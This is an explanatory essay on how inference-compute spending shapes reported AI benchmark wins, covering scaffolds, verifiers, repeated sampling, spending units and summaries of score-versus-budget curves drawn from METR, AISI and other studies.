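# What a Developer's Hardware Spending Reveals About an AI System's Capability

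## Inference hardware and the problem of reading a reported win

Inference compute is the computing used to run a trained AI model on a task, as opposed to training it. Many AI systems do better with more inference compute, because the developer can let a model work for longer or run many copies at once. So when a developer reports that a system has beaten a human expert or solved an open problem, the result depends on both the system and how much inference compute the developer chose to use.

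Suppose a developer wants its system to beat a target, such as a champion team's score on a set of hard puzzles. The system falls short on one machine, so the developer tries two, then four, and keeps doubling. On 64 machines, the system passes the champions' score, and the developer announces, "Our system beats the target."

A reader who sees only that sentence learns that the system can reach the score under some conditions. That is useful, but the reader doesn't learn that the developer used 64 machines or that six failures came before the win. The reader also can't tell whether the developer would have gone on to 128 machines, or whether a rival system would have won on 64 too. How much any of this should change the reader's opinion of the system is less obvious than it looks, and working it out requires defining some terms.

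### Training a model and running it

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) divides the life of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text as the developer's computers adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. In post-training, the developer refines the model with feedback on its answers. In deployment, people use the finished model. Running the model at this last stage is called inference, and each run costs money.

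Inference and pre-training compute partly substitute for each other. Ord cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI that ten times more inference compute on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Inference compute is also easier to direct at a single target. A developer can use 1,000 times more of it on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one, whereas a tenfold increase in pre-training raises the cost of every task.

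A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Reasoning models write extra tokens to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in its developer guide that a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens. Users cannot see them but pay for them as output.

Users can also set a reasoning effort, which on OpenAI's models runs from "none" or "low" up to "max", depending on the model. A separate "pro" mode makes the model do more work at any given effort level. These labels are a poor measure of spending. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The labels also mean different things on different models. For example, "high" on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces a different amount of thinking from "high" on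 Claude Sonnet 5. Two systems that both ran at "high effort" may therefore have used quite different amounts of computing.

### Scaffolds and verifiers

Few reported wins come from a bare model answering a question once. The model usually runs inside a scaffold (many sources call it a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. A scaffold might let the model run code, or summarise its earlier work when a conversation grows too long to fit in its memory. The choice of scaffold also affects spending. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares scaffolds for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in puzzle games and mazes. One scaffold had the agent stop and report a difficulty before carrying on, and it used more cost-weighted tokens than the baseline in every comparison. Some of the benefit of a clever scaffold may just come from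 using more inference when the agent is stuck.

A verifier is anything that checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker for a mathematical proof or a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program's behaviour. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used several kinds across seven benchmarks: unit tests for software, code that checks answers in mathematics, secret strings that an agent can find only by breaking into a system, and a second language model as judge where no more reliable check was available.

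Verifiers matter because extra spending mostly produces more attempts and revisions, and a person or program has to pick out the good ones. McFadyen and several co-authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that gains appear strongest where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, as in code and mathematics. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

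### One long run or many runs side by side

A developer can spend more on inference in two basic ways. Serial spending pays for one longer run, in which the model can explore, notice an error and go back. Parallel spending pays for many runs at the same time, each starting from scratch.

The arithmetic of parallel spending is simple if the attempts are independent. When each has probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

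$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a $p = 0.02$ chance of success on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 64 attempts produce at least one success about 73% of the time without any improvement in the model.

That 73% counts as a win only if something can pick out the successful attempt. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) writes the candidates as a set $S = \{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}$ and the final answer as $s^* = \mathcal{V}(S)$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the selection mechanism. If $\mathcal{V}$ is a proof checker, one valid proof among 64 is enough, but if it is a majority vote, one right answer may well lose to 63 wrong ones. In a 2024 paper quoted in METR's (2026) review of capability metrics, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that voting and similar methods level off after several hundred samples in domains without automatic verifiers.

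Serial spending is harder to reduce to a formula, since each step depends on the ones before. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* helps explain the difference. It finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale. If a task needs around ten million tokens, ten separate runs of one million each will probably all fail, although the total is the same.

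Whether sequential or parallel attempts work better depends on the task. *The Sequential Edge* compares them at equal token budgets on five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. Sequential chains, in which the model builds on its previous attempts, beat parallel voting in 95.6% of configurations, by as much as 46.7% in accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues found parallel attempts most useful on question-and-answer benchmarks and least useful where an agent works in a computer environment that keeps its state from step to step. So two developers with the same model and the same bill can report different scores. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* also points out that "pass@N", a common label for the share of problems a model solves within N tries, covers different measurements depending on whether the tries were independent samples, refinements of one another or extensions of one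 long run.

Even when spending is serial, runs of different lengths can be hard to compare, because an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. METR, which evaluates AI models, warns that a score taken partway through a long run is comparable with the score of a short run only if the agent's behaviour did not depend on how long it expected to work.

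In the opening case, "64 machines" could describe either kind of spending. The machines may have run 64 separate attempts at the puzzles, or they may have worked together on a single search.

### Units of spending

People report spending in tokens, dollars, elapsed time or chips. Suppose that one machine produces a million tokens an hour and costs $5 an hour to rent. Three ways of using such machines look like this:

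| Run | Tokens | Dollars | Elapsed time | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine for an hour | 1 million | $5 | 1 hour | 1 |
| One machine for 64 hours | 64 million | $320 | 64 hours | 1 |
| 64 machines for an hour | 64 million | $320 | 1 hour | 64 |

A reader who knows only that the run took an hour can't tell the first row from the third, because parallel runs cost more without taking longer. The number of machines doesn't distinguish the first row from the second. Token counts and dollar costs show the difference in scale but are the same for the last two rows, even though those two runs can end in different scores, as the comparisons of serial and parallel spending showed.

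Each unit also has its own problems. A large model uses more computing per token than a small one, and evaluators differ on which tokens they count. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens, but not those of the model that judges the answers. They also had to convert limits that others had set in turns or hours into tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million. These conversions depend on how their own agents behaved, so a faster or terser agent would give different numbers.

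Costs in dollars are easy to understand and often lower than the token counts suggest. In tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. A full evaluation is expensive because of the number of tasks and repeats. But prices change, and a developer that owns its chips doesn't pay the list price. A low price per token can also mislead. Anthropic notes in its teaching material that a more expensive model that solves a problem efficiently often costs less per finished task than a cheaper, less efficient one.

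A token count also leaves out costs outside the model, such as human labour and the computing for experiments. METR (2026) separates these two costs from each other and from token cost in its study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A chip count means little without the type of chip and the number of hours.

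Another problem with all four units is that spending is partly a result of performance. An agent that reaches a later level of a game keeps working and spending after a weaker run has stopped. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* gives this as a reason not to read higher spending as the cause of a higher score.

A higher score can also cost less. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under the same scaffold, the model scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. This is probably because the model needs fewer moves when it reasons more about each one.

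### Four choices behind a reported win

A developer that announces a win has decided how much to spend, when to stop, what to publish and which system to credit. It can be scrupulous about three of these decisions and still mislead readers through the fourth.

A test result can mislead if the model was given too much or too little compute. Anthropic advises customers to use the "max" setting of Claude Fable 5.2 mainly for measuring the model's ceiling, and to start at "high" for ordinary work. A reader who sees a score from the top setting may expect it from a product that normally runs on a lower one. Too little compute can make a model look less capable than it is. One of AISI's tests simulates a cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have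 recorded a failure caused by the token limit.

A developer that stops at the first success doesn't learn how often the system would succeed again, and that success may have been lucky. Stopping there also requires a verifier to check each answer, and its help contributes to the score. Most people who put a hard question to a chatbot have no such verifier. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the test, they told the model whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other, they gave no such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without.

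Developers can also choose which results to publish. The developer in the opening case made seven runs and announced one. If each run lasted an hour, the winning run took 64 machine-hours and the whole series took 127. Developers can choose among results from different settings in the same way. ARC Prize published twelve results for GPT-6 Astra, one for each combination of six effort levels and two scaffolds, and they range from 17.5% to 99.9%. The highest and lowest scores are both real results, but quoting only one would give readers the opposite impression of the model from quoting only the other.

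The last choice is whether "our system" means the model alone or the model together with its scaffold and hardware. Most of the spread in the Astra results comes from the scaffold. Under ARC Prize's standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The other scaffold uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even at the "none" effort setting, 34 points above its best result under the standard scaffold.

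The headline comparison that spread afterwards set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that these figures come from different tests, since Sol's came from the standard scaffold. Astra's comparable figure is 62.7%, still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already argued, when it published its own results for Sol, that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that fair comparisons require a standard setup without any provider's special settings. Both are right, because a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features wants to know how the combination performs, while a researcher comparing models from several companies needs the setup held constant. In the opening case, the gap between the model and the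 tested setup is even wider, because a customer who buys the model does not get the 64 machines.

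## Capability as a score that depends on spending

Each time a developer doubles the hardware and runs a model again, the result adds a point to a curve of score against hardware. The same model may fail on one machine and beat champions on 64. People who speak of a model's "true capability" usually mean some feature of that curve, but they rarely say which one, and different features can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

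### Five summaries of a score curve

METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics provides notation for comparing these features. Let $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ be the scores that an AI agent and a human reach with expenditure $x$. The required spending is the inverse $s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$, the least expenditure at which the agent reaches a score $\bar{s}$. Expenditure can be measured in tokens, time or money, but a comparison with humans needs a unit that applies to both.

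Take two invented models, Flat and Steep, and a human expert, all working on the same task:

| Dollars spent | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 50 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Steep | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Human | 0 | 5 | 30 | 70 | 95 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget, $s_A(\bar{x})$. At 10 dollars Flat leads by 50 to 40, and at 100 dollars Steep leads by 60 to 55. A single score is enough if the curve has levelled off by the chosen budget, but it misleads when evaluators spend far less than the task requires. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher…*, by Joel Becker and a co-author, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's creator estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. A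 low score on WeirdML may therefore reflect the small budget more than the agent's ability.

An evaluator can instead raise spending until the curve levels off and report the score at that plateau. Flat's plateau is 56. Steep doesn't level off in the range tested, so the metric is undefined for it. A plateau can also appear because an agent stops early. In PostTrainBench, agents get ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model. Becker and a co-author point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher.

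Required spending is the amount of money a model needs to reach a fixed score. Flat needs 10 dollars to reach a score of 50, and Steep needs about 32 if its curve is straight on a logarithmic scale between the tested points. For a score of 60, Steep needs 100 dollars and no amount is enough for Flat. So this metric can favour either model, depending on the target. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the cost of reaching a given score on one popular index of AI ability falls by a factor of about 73 a year. Tracking only that cost would show old abilities getting cheaper but miss what the newest models can do for the first time.

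The return to further spending is the slope of the curve. Increasing spending from 100 to 1,000 dollars raises Steep's score by 20 points and Flat's by one. METR describes two common ways to express this return, as points gained per tenfold increase in spending or as an elasticity, which is the change in the logarithm of the score divided by the change in the logarithm of spending. Elasticity makes weak models look better because a small gain is large relative to a low score. If doubling the spending raises an agent's score from 1 to 2, its elasticity is 1, but if the same doubling raises the score from 80 to 90, the elasticity is only 0.17.

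The last summary brings in the human. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the highest budget at which the agent still matches or beats a person with the same money:

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}.$$

If straight lines connect the points in the table, Flat's horizon is about 440 dollars and Steep's is about 4,600. Both models score higher than the human on small budgets and lower on large ones, as METR expects on most tasks today. The horizon has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget, and METR warns that it becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. For example, if an agent scores 35 points and a human scores 30 at 100 dollars, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points for the agent and 11 for the human, the human catches up at 10 million dollars. If the agent's true score at 100 dollars was 34, the human catches up at 1 million, so a one-point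 error changes the horizon tenfold.

None of these numbers is the true capability. To choose between Flat and Steep, a buyer has to decide what a point is worth. METR expresses this as a utility function $U(s, x)$ of score and expenditure. If a point is worth 10 dollars, the best plan is to run Steep with a budget of 100. If a point is worth 5 dollars, the best plan is to run Flat with a budget of 10.

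The choice of summary matters much less when one system's score curve is at least as high as another's at every budget, because readers can then rank the two without picking a budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses "grasp" for the performance levels that a system can reach at each budget of computing work. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can match every level the second reaches without using more work. The curves for Flat and Steep cross, so neither system dominates.

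Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adds that when two systems' score curves are compared, both systems must get the same amount of outside information about the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a program searches for a secret string of $n$ binary digits by testing every possibility. A hint that gives away the first $\lambda$ digits cuts the work from $2^n$ tests to $2^{n-\lambda}$. For a 20-digit string, a ten-digit hint reduces the number of tests from about a million to 1,024. So a human who steers a model towards the right approach can shift its curve as much as a large increase in hardware would.

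### Whether a thousand tries count as trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, extend one family of philosophical accounts of human ability to models. They propose that a model has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the proposal doesn't depend on models having intentions. They identify a language model with the mathematical function its weights compute, and treat the sampling method, prompt and tools as background conditions of a test.

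The word "reliably" rules out flukes, and "if it tried" means that failures caused by bad testing don't count. But the definition must also specify what counts as one try. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 1% of attempts. If a try is a single attempt, the model lacks the capability, because it almost always fails. But if a developer runs it 1,000 times and passes the results through a proof checker, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99.996%, so the model has the capability if all those runs count as one try.

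A patient thief can open a three-digit bicycle lock by trying all 1,000 combinations, but it would be odd to say that the thief knows the combination. Similarly, "this system can find a proof of the theorem" may be true of the model, the checker and the thousand runs together, while "this model can prove the theorem when asked" is false. A thousand tries count as trying if the claim is about the whole arrangement and the people who will rely on it can afford the same arrangement. Sunehag makes a similar distinction between grasp and "grind", which is success that takes a lot of work.

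Benchmarks can measure capability and reliability separately. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents three times on each of up to 300 office, media and dialogue tasks. It reports the share of tasks an agent passed at least once, as a ceiling on capability, and the share it passed all three times, as a floor on reliability. An agent with a 70% chance of passing every task on each attempt would score 97% on the first measure and 34% on the second. When Ye and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random, the first score stayed fairly stable, while the second fell by up to 24 percentage points.

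The cut-off for calling a model unable to do a task also depends on the number of tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning changes reasoning in language models, counts a task as effectively out of a model's reach if the success rate is below about 2.3%. That is roughly the highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after 128 straight failures. But a model with a 2% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

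### Why repeated attempts raise scores

These numbers come from the formula $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds when each succeeds with probability $p$. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. For $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, the chance of success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The first few attempts add almost one percentage point each, and ten attempts give 9.6%. Later attempts add less, because an extra attempt makes a difference only if every earlier one failed. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts.

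Solving for $k$ gives the spending needed for a chosen reliability $\alpha$, measured in attempts:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil.$$

In an example from Sunehag, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds in four out of ten needs five. A developer can therefore reach the same reliability by training the model to succeed four times as often or by paying for about four times as many attempts, and the announcement of a win would not show which the developer had done.

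Price matters as well as the success rate. METR cites cost-of-pass, a metric by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $100 per success on average, while one that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $50.

A benchmark contains many tasks, and they are seldom equally hard. This changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of task, on which a model's chance per attempt is 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The percentages of tasks solved at least once are then:

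| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% tasks | 10 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% tasks | 1 | 10 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% tasks | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.01% tasks | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 63 |
| Average | 3 | 19 | 43 | 68 | 91 |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 23 to 25 points to the average benchmark score. The curve for each kind of task is S-shaped, but the average rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale because the model begins to solve harder tasks as it runs out of easier ones. If the model had no chance on half of the tasks, the average would flatten at 50%, however many attempts the developer paid for.

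Bradley Brown and colleagues found such lines in *Large Language Monkeys*, their 2024 study of repeated sampling. In a passage that METR quotes, they report that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, often in a log-linear way. According to METR's review, the accuracy of AlphaCode, an older DeepMind system for programming contests, rose from close to 0% with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries, but roughly doubling that to over 30% took a million tries.

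All of this assumes a verifier. Without one, the answer has to be chosen some other way, and more attempts can make the choice worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30%. After 100 attempts, the right answer is almost certainly among the candidates, but the wrong one is probably the most common. A majority vote becomes more likely to pick that wrong answer as the sample grows, whereas a single attempt would have been right 30% of the time. This helps explain why the accuracy of voting levelled off after several hundred samples in the work of Bradley Brown and colleagues.

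An imperfect verifier creates a different problem, because the formula for repeated attempts also applies to its mistakes. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability $q$, then $k$ independent bad answers produce at least one false success with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. McFadyen and colleagues estimated this risk for the language model that graded answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Two stronger models regraded a sample, and by their grades the original judge had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. That error rate of about 0.05% could inflate a score by at most 0.5% over ten attempts and 4.9% over 100.

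### Measured curves on seven benchmarks

The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues has the broadest set of measured score curves. Its main experiment covers three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model used the same simple scaffold and ran each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submitted answers were right and five without. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue.

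The researchers then compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at a much larger one. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest. Its last column shows the average gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
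|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets raised scores most on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. HealthBench scores hardly changed, even though the budget grew 625-fold. TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third, and the gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget.

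The measured gain from a larger budget depends heavily on which budget is treated as "typical". AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The study itself finds gains of about one point or less on the same benchmarks because its baselines are 7.3 million and 16 million tokens.

The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. It comes from 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, and the standard deviation of the gains across models was 11.0 points. The problems are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, which was tested with 100 questions, the gains were 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

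The two remaining benchmarks test hacking skills. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a secret string, and the other is The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack mentioned earlier. AISI had already collected these results under similar conditions, with up to 50 million tokens per run on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the token limit. On The Last Ones, two of the five models had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so because it could get no further, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, because it had already completed most of the attack.

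Dividing the same budget differently also changed the scores. When the researchers split the full budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run solved it, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 2.8 points and lowered the scores of the three newest models named, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models apparently made better use of one long run.

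### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, because it solves the old ones more often, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

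Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and the newest model, the estimated chance of reaching a problem of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The largest reduction was on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. These totals are hard to compare because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. The spending required for a fixed score would reflect that reduction but not the growth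 in reach, which was larger and more consistent.

The study's scoring is generous, because a run counts as a success if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. For the runs without feedback, the researchers also tried counting only the first or only the last answer, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that a second language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

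Crediting the best answer can also inflate a score when grading is noisy. On HealthBench, allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate by 14.2 points, although larger budgets added almost nothing. The automated judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where 0.38 counted as a success. The highest of several noisy grades is too high on average, even though McFadyen and colleagues found that the errors went up about as often as down and expect them to cancel out on average. Some of the 14.2 points may therefore come from grading errors.

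### How a budget changes the apparent pace of progress

A fixed token limit can distort a trend over time as well as a single score. METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. For its hacking tasks, AISI uses a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the leading models' horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024.

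Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also makes the fitted trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every 2.9 months, though AISI's two estimates cover different periods. These horizons also come from fitting a curve to runs that the token limit cut short, a method with its own assumptions.

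The trend is plausibly steeper under a higher token cap because a low cap holds back the newest models most. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks. It found that the tokens needed rise with the time a human needs, following a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore takes an agent 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A weak model fails on long tasks whatever the budget, so a low cap barely affects its score. A newer, stronger model could finish some of them but runs out of tokens first.

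Raising the token cap does not always improve the measurement. METR notes that AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some comparisons because without it the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. Harder tasks would solve this problem, but they are expensive to build and run.

### Whether the curve ever flattens

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues against relying on any single number to measure a model's capability. He points out that performance depends more and more on inference compute, as longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents turn extra spending into higher scores. He therefore proposes judging models by whole curves of performance against compute. If every curve levelled off at an affordable budget, the score at the plateau would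 be a natural candidate for true capability.

Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, found more signs of a limit. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published benchmark results by the number of tokens used and averaged the scores of the ten best models in each group. In every half-year period, the gain per extra token shrinks as token use grows, and past some point scores stop rising. That point has generally moved to higher token counts over time. Training compute also still matters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to score 70%.

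Shrinking gains per token don't contradict Brown. Suppose that a score follows $s(x) = a + b\log_{10}x$. Each extra token adds less than the one before, because the slope is proportional to $1/x$, but each tenfold increase in spending still adds $b$ points until the score reaches the top of the scale. Ruiloba Portilla's claim that scores stop rising would mean a real limit, but the evidence for it is weaker. Most of the data points come from different models, so the groups with the highest spending may contain models that are wordy or that struggled. The exception is a comparison that ran two open models from OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort, and there scores usually rose with spending.

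Becker and a co-author describe how METR's staff expected models to quickly stop benefiting from more attempts at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems METR had built. When the staff collected more data, the gains never quite leveled off. Scores did typically level off within a single long attempt, but models kept improving by making many short attempts and keeping the best. This was possible because agents could see their scores as they worked.

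That detail probably explains much of the disagreement. RE-Bench, hacking tasks and formal proofs have built-in checks, and the evidence that scores on them plateau at practical budgets is weak. Even the flat curve on HealthBench comes from only one scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues say that a different scaffold or a different way of dividing the budget might still produce gains.

### Paying more for the same task or taking on larger tasks

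Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why a developer's bill can rise, though people often take any rise as a sign that the developer is buying progress with hardware. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, proposes measuring an agent's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person earns $100 an hour and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $5 each. If this year's model does ten-hour tasks for $50, spending per task has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human price. Greenblatt doesn't count this as inference scaling, because larger tasks take people more work too, and this kind of progress could continue without making AI less competitive. If this year's model instead spends $50 on a one-hour task to get a better result, its cost has risen to 50% of the human price. Another tenfold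 increase would make the model five times as expensive as the person.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 came from AIs completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a partial exception, because much higher spending relative to humans probably contributed to it. The plots illustrating the argument use invented data, so they don't test it. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a human, which gives the argument some support, at least for software and hacking. A proper test would track the cost of successive models on the same tasks and compare it with human wages.

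An agent's cost as a fraction of a human's may also rise quickly where work is easy to check. Greenblatt guesses that in such fields an eightfold increase in compute might double the length of task that an agent can handle. Each doubling would multiply the agent's cost relative to a human's by four, so an agent that started at 5% would pass 300% after three doublings. A developer might willingly pay that much for a famous result. The comparison can't be made for a problem that no human has solved, because nobody knows what a human solution would have cost.

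## What one win at one level of spending shows

A reader with a system's whole score curve could look up how much spending it needs to beat a target, but an announcement usually gives only one point on that curve. In the opening case, the developer reports that the system, running on 64 machines, beat the champions' score, and the reader wants to know how many machines it needed.

The simplest version of the problem leaves out luck. Suppose that the system always wins if it has at least $R$ machines and always loses if it has fewer, so $R$ is its required spending. Then a win on 64 machines shows only that $R \le 64$. The system may have needed all 64 or just one. If the developer also reports that the system lost on 32, the reader knows that $32 < R \le 64$.

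### Required spending as a censored quantity

Statisticians call a measurement censored when it only bounds the quantity of interest. A win on 64 machines gives an upper bound on required spending, while a failure on 64 gives a lower bound if the developer then gives up. A failure on 32 followed by a win on 64 gives both bounds, so the result is interval-censored.

Microbiologists have the same problem when they measure how much of an antibiotic stops a bacterium from growing. They usually test a series of concentrations, each double the last, and report the lowest one that works. A reported value of 2 mg per litre is equally compatible with any true value between 1 and 2, because they tested nothing in between (Woodward, 2026, *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics*).

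Treating the reported concentration as the true one causes errors mostly in one direction. In one of Woodward's examples, a doctor divides a patient's exposure to a drug by this concentration to judge whether the dose is strong enough. The ratio is 100 using the reported concentration, but its median is about 141 after allowing for the untested gap, so the drug is probably working better than the doctor would conclude from the ratio of 100. Similarly, a reader who takes 64 as the required number of machines will usually underrate the system. If $R$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 32 and 64 on a logarithmic scale, its median is about 45.

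Testing intermediate levels reduces the uncertainty. Woodward suggests running a second series of concentrations between those in the first, which narrows it from twofold to about 1.5-fold. A developer could similarly try 48 machines.

The lower bound is less certain than the upper one because it assumes that the developer changed only the number of machines between the two runs. If engineers also fixed a bug or rewrote the prompt after the system failed on 32 machines, the improved system might have won on 32 as well.

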